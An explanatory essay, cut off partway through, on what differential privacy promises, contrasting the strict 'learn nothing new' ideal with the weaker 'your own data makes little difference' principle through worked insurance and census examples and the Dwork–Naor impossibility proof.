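# Should being in a dataset let others learn more about you? The privacy principle and its limits

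## The principle and the terms needed to state it

Organisations that hold records about people publish tables, averages, research findings and trained models computed from those records. Data privacy, a field of statistics and computer science, studies how much these publications reveal about the people in the records. Under one principle in the field, anything an outsider can learn about a person from a publication should be something they could have learned nearly as well if the publisher had left out that person's data. The US Census Bureau based the confidentiality protections of its 2020 census on a version of this principle. People still disagree about whether the principle captures what is meant by privacy, and much of the argument goes back to one example about smoking.

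Suppose a study links smoking to lung disease. A health insurer that knew nothing of the link reads the study and raises its premiums for smokers. It knows that Alice smokes, so her premium goes up. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives roughly this example, and variants recur throughout the literature.

Did the study violate Alice's privacy? Her insurer now knows more about her, and that knowledge costs her money. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes a smoker harmed in the same way, though he may also benefit if the finding prompts him to quit. Dwork and Roth think his information was not "leaked", because his premium would have risen whether or not he was in the study.

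Under that answer, it matters a good deal whether Alice took part. If she didn't, the researchers had none of her data to disclose. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chain smoker born after 1972, the year a large American cancer study ended. The study cannot have used this smoker's data, but anyone can infer from it that the smoker has a raised risk of lung cancer. If Alice did take part, some of what the insurer learned may have come from her record. Stating how much requires a few terms.

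### Releases, adversaries and beliefs

A *release* is anything computed from personal data and made available, such as a table, a study result or a trained model. A *member* is a person whose data went into it. To judge whom a release exposes, one has to know how the publisher computed it, because the output alone is a poor guide. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-specialists, imagine a school employee who publishes a "representative" grade average of 3.5. The figure looks harmless, but if she copied it from the alphabetically first pupil, she has disclosed that pupil's grade. She then combines the most common first name, the most common surname, the average age and the average grade, which produces a description of a fourteen-year-old called John Smith with an average of 3.1. A week later a real John Smith joins the class. The release contains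 his name but reveals nothing from his records, because the school had none when she computed it.

An *adversary* is anyone who uses a release to learn about a particular person, with or without malice, such as an insurer pricing a policy or a curious neighbour. *Side information* is whatever the adversary knows from other sources. In Alice's case it is the fact that she smokes, without which the insurer would learn nothing special about her from the study. In another of the primer's stories, side information helps a student learn about a former classmate from two articles that each seemed safe alone. In March, a professor writes that a university has 3,005 first-year students, 202 of them from families earning over $350,000 a year. A month later, a colleague gives the figures as 3,004 and 201. The student subtracts, asks around about who has left, and concludes that the parents of the classmate,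 John, probably earn more than $350,000.

An adversary's *belief* is the probability the adversary gives to some statement about a person, and learning about that person means a change in this belief. Kasiviswanathan and Smith model the change with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Their adversary starts with a weight on every possible version of the whole database, and these weights express all of the adversary's side information. After seeing the release, the adversary multiplies each database's weight by the probability that this database would have produced that release, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The belief that Alice has lung disease is the total weight of the databases in which she has it.

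### One case, three measures

The numbers in this example are invented. The insurer knows that Alice smokes but not that smoking affects the risk of lung disease, so it gives her the general population's 5% chance of having it. Researchers then study 1,000 smokers, not including Alice, and publish their finding that 150 of them have lung disease. The insurer raises Alice's estimate to 15%. If the researchers had also included Alice, and she had the disease, the count would have been 151 out of 1,001. An insurer that applies the published rate to every smoker would then put her at about 15.1%.

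The *before-and-after comparison* is between the insurer's belief before the release and its belief afterwards. The gap is about 10 percentage points, or 10.1 with Alice's record included. The *with-and-without comparison* is between the insurer's belief after a study that includes Alice's record, 15.1%, and its belief after a study that leaves it out, 15%. The gap is 0.1 percentage points. The *total risk* is the probability that the adversary is right about Alice after the release, whatever the cause, which is 15.1% here.

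Nearly all of what the insurer learned is therefore *population knowledge*, a pattern that holds for people in general and that the researchers would have found without any particular participant. Removing any one participant from the larger study changes the published rate by less than a tenth of a point.

The primer by Nissim and colleagues gives a similar calculation for a hypothetical 65-year-old, Gertrude, who holds a $100,000 life insurance policy. Her insurer puts her chance of dying within a year at 1% and charges her $1,000. A medical study that she declined to join then finds that coffee drinkers suffer more strokes. Gertrude drinks coffee, so the insurer raises its estimate to 2% and her premium to $2,000. If she had joined, and the researchers had published only results with a strict level of differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how far one person's data can affect a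 release), the estimate could have risen to at most 2.02% and her premium to $2,020. Her premium might also not have changed at all. If the insurer had instead obtained her own test results, which suggest a 50% chance of a fatal stroke, the premium could have passed $50,000.

| Measure | What it sets against what | Alice (invented) | Gertrude (Nissim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Belief before the release, belief after it | about 10 points | at most 1.02 points |
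| With-and-without comparison | Belief after a release that used her data, belief after one that did not | 0.1 points | at most 0.02 points |
| Total risk | Nothing; the final belief alone | 15.1% | at most 2.02% |

Alice's 0.1 points is not a general estimate of how much taking part changes what others can learn about a person. If the study had only 20 other smokers, 3 of them ill, the rate without her would still be 15%, but her record would raise it to 4 in 21, or 19%. The adversary's side information can matter far more than the size of the study. If an insurer knows that Alice took part and already has the results of the other 1,000 participants, it can subtract the 150 cases it knows about from the published "151 out of 1,001" and be certain that Alice is ill. Without her record, it would have put her chance of illness at 15%, so the same published figure now gives a with-and-without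 gap of 85 points instead of 0.1.

Kifer and colleagues run into the same difficulty with a count of 52-year-old women. The count is 523 with a woman called Jessie in the data and 522 without her. What an attacker can learn about Jessie from the 523 depends on what the attacker already knows and how they reason, and the researchers suggest that economists and statisticians would disagree about the answer. A privacy promise that holds only against poorly informed attackers is of little use, since a publisher rarely knows who will read the release or what else they have read.

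Researchers call a belief before the evidence a "prior" and a belief after it a "posterior", so they call the before-and-after comparison "prior-to-posterior" and the with-and-without comparison "posterior-to-posterior" or "counterfactual". Total risk is also called "absolute disclosure risk", which the National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024) defines as how likely an intruder is to learn the sensitive information about a respondent. Many researchers also use ratios instead of the differences in the table. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, define the with-and-without comparison as the belief with the person's data divided by the belief without it. For Alice, that ratio is about 1.01, while the before-and-after ratio is about 3. Researchers also differ in how they build the "without" case.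 Pathiraja and Reiter remove the person's record, while Kifer and colleagues replace it with a fixed stand-in, which keeps the number of records the same.

Researchers have not settled on one measure. Pathiraja and Reiter use the with-and-without comparison that Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues recommended in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), but they do not think it is necessarily better than the before-and-after comparison. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the before-and-after change to study how confidently an adversary can tell that someone is in the dataset. It argues that someone deciding whether to publish needs to know what publication would add, which the adversary's final belief does not show.

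### Two strengths of the principle

The strong form of the principle is that an adversary should learn nothing new about anyone from a release. The weak form is that an adversary should learn nothing more about a person *because the release used that person's data*. Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare the two by when the adversary's conclusions must stay the same, which is whether or not one person's record was in the database for the weak form, and whether or not anyone used the database for the strong form.

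The smoking study violates the strong form, since the insurer learned something new about Alice even if she never took part. But if the insurer merely applies the published rate, the study comes within a tenth of a point of meeting the weak form. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a version of the strong form in 1977, and differential privacy is a precise version of the weak form.

People often mistake one form for the other, partly because of the wording. Dwork and Roth describe differential privacy as a promise from the data holder to the data subject that begins "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise", then limit it to the effects of allowing one's own data to be used. Anyone who remembers only the first half has the strong form in mind and will feel cheated when an insurance premium goes up.

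The mathematics can mislead in a similar way, because many theorems about the weak form look like before-and-after statements. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*. Any before-and-after comparison includes what is learned about the population, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of one person's data use one of three methods to exclude it. The first assumes an adversary who already knows every record except the target's. The well-informed insurer above is an example. It already had 1,000 results, and therefore the 15% rate, before the study came out, so its whole jump to certainty came from Alice's record, and the two comparisons agree. The second method assumes that people's records are independent of one another, which Kazan and colleagues consider unreasonable for, say, data on a contagious disease.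 The third makes the with-and-without comparison directly. A reader who overlooks the assumption behind a theorem of the first or second kind will think it guarantees far more than it does.

The same confusion has appeared in public debate. In 2021 a research team reported that it could predict voters' ethnicity from surname and address about as well with the Census Bureau's newly protected data as with the older figures, and questioned the protection for that reason. Ten specialists in differential privacy and cryptography replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) that the team had confused a pattern in the population with the details of individual respondents. They compared this to treating the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a breach of smokers' medical records. They were defending the weak form. Someone who holds the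 strong form would see no mistake, because people could learn something about particular voters from the predictions.

This disagreement has produced four views of what a privacy violation is. The first is that a release should reveal nothing new about anyone, so Alice can complain about all ten points whether or not she joined the study. The second is only that including her own data should make no difference, so she can complain about 0.1 points at most. The third is that the total risk is what counts, because an insurer who is 15.1% sure that Alice is ill can act on that belief wherever it came from. The fourth is that guessing a private fact about Alice from general patterns can itself violate her privacy, even if nobody collected a record from her.

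## The view that a release should reveal nothing new about anyone

In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed a definition of disclosure that would support Alice's complaint. Under his definition, a disclosure occurs whenever published statistics let somebody determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without the statistics. He wanted a definition precise enough for statistical agencies to use, and the one he proposed is very broad. The person can belong to the group surveyed or to the wider population around it, so a survey of Swedish citizens living in Sweden can produce a disclosure about a Swede in Chicago. The fact can be anything, whether or not the survey asked about it.

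American officials took up the definition almost at once. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) reprints it nearly word for word. The subcommittee that wrote the report, with Dalenius as a consultant, found no generally accepted definition in law or the literature, and it worked through examples of what a broad one would cover. In one of its tables, all 30 people in a county who receive a certain benefit are black, so a reader who knows that someone there receives it also learns that person's race. In another, 28 of the 30 are black, so the reader can put the probability that the person is black at 0.93. The smoking study exposes Alice in much the same way as the second table exposes the recipients, because in both cases a reader applies a published rate to a particular person.

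The subcommittee did not want agencies to prevent everything that the definition covers. It warned that requiring zero risk would end a large proportion of the releases then being made. Dalenius had likewise written that, arguably, an agency can end disclosure "only by elimination of statistics" (quoted in Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024, *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*). In another passage, he called eliminating disclosure "not operationally feasible" (quoted in Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017, *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*). He treated disclosure as a matter of probability. *Data Swapping* (Fienberg and McIntyre, 2005) reports that he and Steven Reiss argued that an agency may release data if it can show that the chance of compromising any individual's data is suitably small.

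The strict ideal now named after Dalenius is partly the work of later readers. Its usual wording is that access to a statistical database should not enable anyone to learn something about an individual that they could not learn without access. Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, identify this as a paraphrase by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, though *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) still prints it as a quotation from Dalenius. The paraphrase turns his definition of disclosure into a rule that disclosure must never happen.

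### The case for the strict ideal

One attraction of the rule is that it doesn't depend on picking anyone out of the data. An older definition, which Ivan Fellegi published in 1972, counted a disclosure only if a reader recognised an individual in the data and then learned something new about them. But a reader can learn the race of all 30 people in the table of black recipients without recognising any of their records. Fellegi's definition may miss this case, which the rule covers because it concerns what readers can learn.

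The strict ideal also matches what a person stands to lose. Alice's insurer charges her the same premium whether it got its 15% from her own record or from the records of a thousand strangers. The strict ideal would assure her that a publication will not leave her worse off, which a promise about the use of her record does not. It would also protect people who never had the chance to refuse to take part.

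Finally, cryptographers had shown that a demand of this kind can be met. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) required that an adversary who knows the encryption method and has the ciphertext (the encrypted message) be unable to learn anything about the original message. Under this standard, called *semantic security*, an eavesdropper can work out practically nothing with the ciphertext that they couldn't have worked out without it.

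In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the recipient can decrypt it. If the method always turned "yes" into the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper expecting either "yes" or "no" could learn the message without decrypting it, by encrypting both words and seeing which result matched. Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random, so that the same word produces a different ciphertext each time. The journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), proves that it is hard for an adversary with limited computing power to extract any information about the message, whatever the possible messages and their probabilities. The proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve.

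Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that a statistical table cannot achieve the same, though it was reasonable to hope it could. That conference paper shares its title with the later primer by Nissim and colleagues. Dwork developed the proof with Naor, and they published a fuller version in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010).

### How the impossibility proof works

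Dwork and Naor introduce the idea with a parable. Suppose a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The adversary learns fairly little from this alone, but can find her exact height by looking up the Lithuanian average in the database and subtracting two inches.

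The proof generalizes this story into an attack on any useful release. A release is useful if readers learn something from it that they could not have predicted. To someone who has not seen the release, the useful answers are therefore like random bits and can be used to hide a secret. Someone who knows both the secret and the answers can combine them into a hint that is useless on its own but reveals the secret to anyone who also reads the release.

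To illustrate the mechanism with a single bit, let the secret s be 1 if Alice has lung disease and 0 if she doesn't. Let the useful answer w be 1 if a forthcoming study finds a disease rate above some threshold and 0 otherwise. The hint is s XOR w, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ.

| Secret s | Useful answer w | Hint: s XOR w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (healthy) | 0 (low rate) | 0 |
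| 0 (healthy) | 1 (high rate) | 1 |
| 1 (ill) | 0 (low rate) | 1 |
| 1 (ill) | 1 (high rate) | 0 |

Suppose the adversary gives Alice a 5% chance of being ill, thinks the study is equally likely to find a high or a low rate, and sees no connection between the two. The adversary then learns that the hint is 1. This means either that Alice is ill and the rate is low, which had a probability of 2.5%, or that she is healthy and the rate is high, which had a probability of 47.5%. The chance that she is ill is now 2.5 out of 50, which is still 5%, so the adversary has learned nothing about her from the hint. The study then reports a low rate. Only the third row of the table fits, so the adversary is now certain that Alice is ill. One published bit has raised the adversary's estimate by 95 percentage points, even though the researchers could have computed that bit from people Alice has never met.

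The trick depends on the answer being hard to predict. If the adversary had already thought a high rate 90% likely, a hint of 0 would by itself have raised their estimate of Alice's chance of illness from 5% to 32%. Part of the leak would then have come from the hint rather than the release. Real statistics are rarely as unpredictable as a coin toss, so much of the general proof is devoted to obtaining nearly perfect random bits from imperfect ones.

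In the general setting, the publisher may use any method to produce the release. The definition of a privacy breach is also left open. Dwork and Naor represent it as a program that examines the database and the adversary's guess and decides whether the guess counts as a breach. They then compare two parties. The adversary has the hint and the release, while a second party, the "simulator", has only the hint. Both know in advance how likely each possible database is. For a secret ℓ bits long, the proof needs three assumptions:

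- The useful answers are hard to guess. Dwork and Naor measure this by *min-entropy*, which is k bits if the likeliest set of answers has a probability of 2^−k. They require 3ℓ bits plus a margin.
- Nearly every database contains a secret of that length. The chance that it doesn't is at most γ.
- The release gives some protection by itself. An adversary with no hint succeeds with a probability of at most μ. (If this were false, the release would already have failed.)

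The hint-writer runs the useful answers through a *randomness extractor*, a procedure that turns a long, unevenly random string into a shorter, almost perfectly random one. The extractor also needs a few truly random bits, called a seed. The hint contains the seed, along with the secret masked by XOR with the extracted bits. An adversary who reads the release learns the answers, runs the same extractor with the same seed, and removes the mask to recover the secret.

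The secret and the answers come from the same database, so knowing the secret might make the answers easier to guess and weaken the mask. Dwork's 2006 version assumes that the answers stay unpredictable even to someone who knows the secret. The 2010 version derives this from the requirement of 3ℓ bits. If the secret often made the answers easy to guess, someone could guess the secret and then the answers, and would succeed more often than that requirement allows.

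The adversary succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − γ. The simulator succeeds with a probability of at most μ + η + 2^−ℓ, where η is the extractor's departure from perfect randomness. The gap between them is therefore at least

1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^−ℓ).

If the secret is 20 bits (enough to single out one possibility in about a million) and γ, μ and η are each 1%, the gap is about 97 percentage points. These values are invented but unremarkable. The useful answers would need about 74 bits of min-entropy, a modest amount for a large set of tables. The attack does not need unusual computing power, provided that someone with the database can find the secret efficiently.

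### Why adding noise does not help

Publishers often add random error, or noise, to their statistics, but the attack can still work. The hint-writer can't know exactly which noisy answers the adversary will see, and one wrong bit can ruin the extracted mask. Dwork and Naor solve this problem with a *fuzzy extractor*, which recovers the same random bits from any version of the answers close enough to the original.

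A toy version uses five answers and a one-bit secret, 1. The hint-writer runs the publisher's method privately and gets the noisy answers 10110. The hint-writer then XORs these with five copies of the secret, 11111, to get the hint 01001. The adversary later sees a slightly different noisy release, 10010, and XORs it with the hint to get 11011. One copy of the secret is wrong because the two sets of noisy answers differ in one position. The other four are right, so the adversary recovers the secret by taking the majority value, 1.

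For longer secrets, a fuzzy extractor replaces simple repetition with an error-correcting code. It also produces a public string, which goes into the hint and helps the adversary correct errors. This string might reveal something about the data, but the hint-writer computes it from a noisy version that the publisher's own method produced, and that version is safe to see on its own by the third assumption. The formula for the gap is the same as before if the useful answers are unpredictable enough to cover the length of the public string as well as the secret, and the noisy answers stay within a fixed distance of the true ones.

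Differential privacy also relies on randomness, so it can't meet the strict ideal either if its answers are accurate enough to be useful. The theorem doesn't apply if a publisher releases nothing or pure noise.

### Why encryption escapes

Semantic security for encryption is close to what Dalenius's readers wanted for statistics. Dwork and Naor trace the difference between the two cases to the requirement that statistics be useful. An encrypted message has to be useful only to its recipient, who holds a key that an eavesdropper lacks. A published table has no key, and the reader it is meant to inform is also the adversary, so the publisher can't inform one without informing the other.

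The hint trick fails against encryption because of this difference. If a hint-writer masks Alice's secret with the content of a message, the eavesdropper can't read the message and so can't remove the mask. Masking the secret with the ciphertext doesn't work either, because encryption is random and a hint-writer who knows only the message can't predict the ciphertext the eavesdropper will see. With statistics, the hint-writer can predict much of what the adversary will see, because the release has to reflect the data.

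### A simpler theorem

Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011) reached a similar conclusion without cryptography in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. They proved that if a release lets a reader tell some possible databases apart with high probability, then there are prior beliefs under which a sensitive fact is equally likely to be true or false before publication and almost certain afterwards.

In an invented example, an adversary is certain that an infection at a boarding school with 1,000 pupils has either spread to 900 of them, including Alice, or reached only 20, not including Alice. The adversary considers the two equally likely. The school then publishes the number of cases with enough noise to shift it by 50 either way, and the figure is 874. The noise hides any individual pupil's contribution very well, but the adversary is now sure that Alice has been infected. To prevent this, the school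 would have to add so much noise that nobody could tell 900 cases from 20.

Here the adversary's initial beliefs already include the side information, so nobody has to write a hint. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) contains an even more basic result: if a release is informative at all, then for any statement not yet settled, some adversary would change its belief in that statement after seeing some possible output. The paper describes Dwork and Naor's theorem as stronger than this result.

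Differential privacy limits the before-and-after change for an adversary who already knows every other record. Bailie and colleagues show that for an adversary with arbitrary beliefs, the limit weakens as the number of records grows, and approaches its weakest as the records become totally dependent on one another. If the limit for the well-informed adversary were a factor of 1.01, the general limit for 1,000 records would be 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000, which is no protection. A publisher who wants to make a promise about before-and-after changes therefore has to make assumptions about what adversaries believe. Kifer and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they rejected such promises for the 2020 census.

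### Is the side information too contrived?

The obvious objection to Dwork and Naor's proof is that nobody behaves like the hint-writer. The hint-writer must already know Alice's secret, and a person who knew it and wanted to expose her could just announce it. Dwork and Naor partly concede the point. They say their result shows that a single, "arguably contrived", adversary exists, and that it gives no reason to abandon research on limiting disclosure. Abowd and Hawes likewise note that limits may exist for particular kinds of side information, even though none holds for all kinds.

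If the hint were the only example, a defender of the strict ideal could reasonably restrict the ideal to adversaries who might really exist. The smoking study makes this hard to do because the insurer's side information is that Alice smokes, which plenty of people know and nobody designed to expose her. Abowd and Hawes trace the case to a real study, Hammond and Horn's 1954 report on smoking and death from lung cancer, which followed 187,866 American men. They point out that any limit tight enough to stop an insurer from drawing conclusions about a smoker would also require the researchers to suppress the finding that smoking causes cancer.

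The hint in the theorem takes the adversary to near certainty, while the smoking study raised the insurer's estimate for Alice from 5% to 15%. The objection therefore holds against the size of the gap in the theorem. But it doesn't undermine the theorem's main lesson, because the smoking study shows the same conflict between informing readers and teaching them nothing about anyone, and does so with an ordinary adversary.

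In either case, the person harmed does not have to be in the data. An average computed from Lithuanian women exposes Terry Gross's height even if she is not one of them. The database supplies only the average, and the side information links it to her, so leaving her out of the database would not protect her. Dalenius allowed for this by including people outside the survey in his definition, but it makes his ideal very hard to act on. A publisher can ask its participants for consent and delete a record on request, but it cannot know which outsiders a future reader will connect to its figures.

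The outsiders can't do much either. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a study in which researchers trained a model to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Even if the researchers had used differential privacy, anyone with the model and a photograph could have guessed the sexual orientation of the person in it, whether or not that person took part in the study. Someone who found this too dangerous would gain little by staying out, and would have to persuade other people to stay out too.

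### Limiting the change instead of forbidding it

Since the strict ideal is out of reach, its defenders can ask that a release change beliefs only slightly, instead of not at all. This is close to what Dalenius and the 1978 subcommittee had in mind, and the idea is still in use. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) notes a parallel between the wording of the 1978 definition and the European Union's Opinion 05/2014. Bailie and colleagues also measure disclosure by the size of the change in belief. A publisher could choose the adversaries it considers realistic, estimate how much each would learn, and withhold anything that would change their beliefs too much.

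Abowd and Hawes object that a limit of this kind fails to separate population knowledge from what depends on one person's record. If the publisher allows beliefs to rise by at most a factor of two, it must withhold the smoking study, which triples the insurer's estimate, even if Alice was never in it. Yet it could release a careless table that drew on Alice's own medical record and raised the insurer's estimate from 5% to 9%. A defender of the ideal can accept this result, because the study harms Alice more than the table would. But withholding the study would also keep Alice and every other smoker from learning a finding that might have persuaded them to quit.

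## The view that only the person's own data should make no difference

Since no useful release can meet the strict ideal, Dwork and her colleague Frank McSherry adopted the weak form of the principle, which limits only what a person's own record adds to what others can learn about them. Kasiviswanathan and Smith report that Dwork and McSherry meant this limit to hold no matter what the adversary already knows.

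Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, gives two reasons for the change. First, a large shift in belief need not violate anybody's privacy. Suppose an adversary believes that everyone has two left feet, then learns from a database that almost everyone has one left foot and one right foot. The adversary's beliefs about every person have changed dramatically, but it is hard to see whose privacy has suffered. Second, staying out of a database doesn't always protect people, as the height example showed, so Dwork proposes limiting the extra risk a person takes on by joining. This also helps researchers, because people are more willing to join a study if joining adds almost nothing to their risk.

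### The definition

Let K be a randomised procedure that turns a database into a release. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. K satisfies *ε-differential privacy* if, for every such pair of databases and every such set,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

One person's record can raise the probability that the output falls in S by at most a factor of e^ε. D and D′ can swap places, so the record can't lower the probability by more than that factor either. The factor is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01, 1.105 when ε is 0.1, and 2.72 when ε is 1. Dwork has ε values of about this size in mind.

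All the probabilities come from the procedure's random choices. The records are fixed, so the publisher doesn't have to assume anything about how common an illness is or what an adversary knows. The publisher doesn't have to list the possible harms either. Suppose S contains every output that would lead an insurer to turn Alice down. If the chance of such an output is 10% without her data, then at ε = 0.1 it is at most about 11% with her data.

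The definition also avoids the dispute about what a count of 523 reveals about Jessie, the 52-year-old woman whose record raises the count from 522. Kifer and colleagues explain that once the procedure is random, it might produce 523 whether or not the database includes her record. The publisher then only has to compare how likely that output is in each case.

### A count with noise

The standard way to publish a count is to add noise from the *Laplace distribution*, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. For a count, the density of the noise at a value z is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|), so the density falls by a factor of e^ε with each unit away from zero.

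In the smoking study, 150 of the other 1,000 participants had lung disease. Alice is the 1,001st, so the true count is 151 if she is ill and 150 if she isn't. Suppose the researchers use ε = 0.1 and publish 160. The noise was +9 if Alice is ill and +10 if she is healthy. Noise of +9 is more likely than +10 by a factor of e^0.1, or 1.105, so the figure favours her being ill by that factor. If they publish 140 instead, the noise was −11 if she is ill and −10 if she is healthy, so the figure favours her being healthy by the same factor. No published figure can favour either possibility more strongly.

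An insurer that already had the other 1,000 results could tell for certain from an exact count whether Alice was ill. With the noisy count, its estimate can rise from 15% to at most 16.3%, or fall to no less than 13.8%. This protection requires noise that can lower the count as well as raise it. If the researchers only added to the count, any published figure below 151 would prove that Alice was healthy.

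The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 people at ε = 0.1, however large the study is. In a study of 1,001 people, that shifts the published rate by about 1.4 percentage points, and in a study of 100,000, by about 0.014 points. Readers can still see that smokers have three times the general population's rate of lung disease.

An older method, *randomised response*, is much less accurate. Each participant secretly flips a coin, answers truthfully on tails, and on heads flips again to choose a random answer. Participants therefore give the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4, which gives an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1. With 1,000 participants, the estimate typically misses the true count by about 27, while a Laplace count with the same ε misses by about 1.3. But the Laplace method requires participants to trust the researchers with their true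 answers.

### Hiding membership and hiding a value

The phrase "differ in one person's record" has two meanings. In the *add-or-remove* version, one database contains the person and the other doesn't. It hides membership, which matters when membership itself is the secret, as in a list of patients with HIV. In the *replacement* version, both databases contain the person but with different data. This version suits a census, where everyone is supposed to take part and people want to hide their answers. Kifer and colleagues explain that the Census Bureau had little choice but to use it in 2020, because the bureau published the exact total population, 331,449,281, and the add-or-remove version requires the number of records to stay secret.

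Replacing a record means removing one and adding another. Each step can change the probability of an output by up to a factor of e^ε, so a procedure with a limit of ε for membership has a limit of 2ε for values. For the count of ill participants, the two limits are the same, because either kind of change alters the count by at most one. But if a publisher releases the number of people in each income bracket, removing Alice lowers one count by one, while changing her income can lower one count and raise another. The same noise then protects her income less well than her membership.

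*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this matters for machine learning. Most software for training models with differential privacy reports the add-or-remove figure, even when the user wants to protect a fact about someone known to be in the training data. The researchers trained models on datasets that differed by one substituted record, then measured how well an attacker could tell which record had been used. The attacks sometimes succeeded more often than the reported ε allows, but were consistent with the limit for replacement. If an adversary already knows that Alice is a member and wants her diagnosis, the safe course is to double an add-or-remove ε.

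### From outputs to beliefs

The definition limits the probabilities of outputs, but Alice cares about what her insurer will believe. Kasiviswanathan and Smith connect the two by imagining two games. In the real game, the publisher runs its procedure A on the full database x, and the adversary sees an output t. In the other, the publisher first replaces Alice's record with a fixed default, such as a blank, and runs A on the resulting database x₋ᵢ. The adversary starts with the same beliefs in both games, knows which one is being played, and updates by Bayes' rule.

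Take any claim, such as "Alice has lung disease". The claim is true in some of the databases the adversary considers possible and false in the others. Let b[x] be the adversary's initial weight on database x. After output t, the odds of the claim are:

- **Real game:** the sum of b[x] × Pr[A(x) = t] over databases where the claim is true, divided by the same sum over databases where it is false.
- **Game with Alice's record blanked:** the same two sums, with Pr[A(x₋ᵢ) = t] in place of Pr[A(x) = t].

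Each x differs from its x₋ᵢ only in Alice's record. Under ε-differential privacy in the replacement version, Pr[A(x) = t] is therefore within a factor of e^ε of Pr[A(x₋ᵢ) = t]. The weights b[x] are the same in both games, so the top and bottom sums each change by at most a factor of e^ε. In the worst case one rises while the other falls, so the odds of any claim differ between the games by at most a factor of e^(2ε).

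Suppose the insurer would give Alice a 15% chance of being ill after a release that left out her data, which is odds of 15 to 85, or 0.176. At ε = 0.1, the factor is e^0.2, or 1.22, so the odds in the real game can be as high as 0.216 or as low as 0.144. The insurer's belief must therefore lie between 12.6% and 17.7%. At ε = 1, the factor is e^2, or 7.4, and the range is 2.3% to 56.6%, which is too wide to reassure many people.

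The argument doesn't depend on the weights b[x], so the limit holds whatever side information the adversary has, even if the adversary believes that people's records are related or has false beliefs about those records.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith measure the distance between the two beliefs by *statistical difference*, the largest gap between the two probabilities for any one claim. They call a procedure *semantically private* if this difference is always small. The limit on the odds keeps it to about 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 46 points at ε = 1. Their proof gives a looser limit of e^(2ε) − 1, or 22 points at ε = 0.1, although they first state the theorem with e^ε − 1.

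The reverse also holds, with different constants. An adversary might give equal weight to two databases that differ only in Alice's record. If the publisher blanks that record, the two become identical, so the adversary stays at 50–50. If semantic privacy allows a gap of at most 5 points, a release that uses her real record can move the adversary no further than 55–45. No output can then be more than 55/45, or about 1.22, times as likely from one database as from the other. A publisher that wants to limit every possible adversary's beliefs in this way therefore needs something close to differential privacy.

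One source of side information is what other publishers release. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of two hospitals that publish patient records after blurring ages and postcodes. Each patient has the same blurred details as at least three others in one hospital's table and at least five others in the other's. An employer knows that an employee aged 28 recently visited both hospitals. She matches four records in one table and six in the other, but AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups, so the employer learns that she has AIDS. If each hospital had instead published statistics with an ε of 0.1, the two releases together would have had an ε of at most 0.2, even if the hospitals hadn't coordinated.

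### Why the limit has to be a ratio

A simpler rule might let one person's record change the probability of any set of outputs by at most a small amount, such as 0.001. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show why this fails. Suppose a procedure picks one of 1,000 participants at random and publishes that person's record in full. Changing Alice's record affects the output only if the procedure picks her, which has a probability of 0.001. The procedure therefore satisfies the rule, even though it exposes someone every time it runs.

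An additive allowance small enough to prevent the exposure would also make the release useless. Turning a database of 1,000 healthy people into one of 1,000 ill people takes 1,000 single-record changes. If each change could shift probabilities by at most 0.00001, all of them together could shift probabilities by at most 0.01, and readers could barely tell the two databases apart.

Limiting the ratio avoids this dilemma. The output "Alice, ill" has a probability of 0.001 if Alice is ill and zero if she isn't. No finite factor turns zero into 0.001, so the random-record procedure fails for every value of ε. But small factors multiply across many records, so a release can help people distinguish very different databases while revealing little about any one person.

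Common measures of attack success can miss leaks that are rare but severe. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) considers a procedure that usually publishes a meaningless constant but occasionally publishes a random person's record. An attacker rarely learns anything about a given target, so the usual graph of correct identifications against false alarms makes the procedure look safe, even though it reveals the target's whole record when it reveals anything.

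### A small allowance for failure

Many publishers use a relaxed version, *(ε, δ)-differential privacy*, which adds a small constant to the limit:

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

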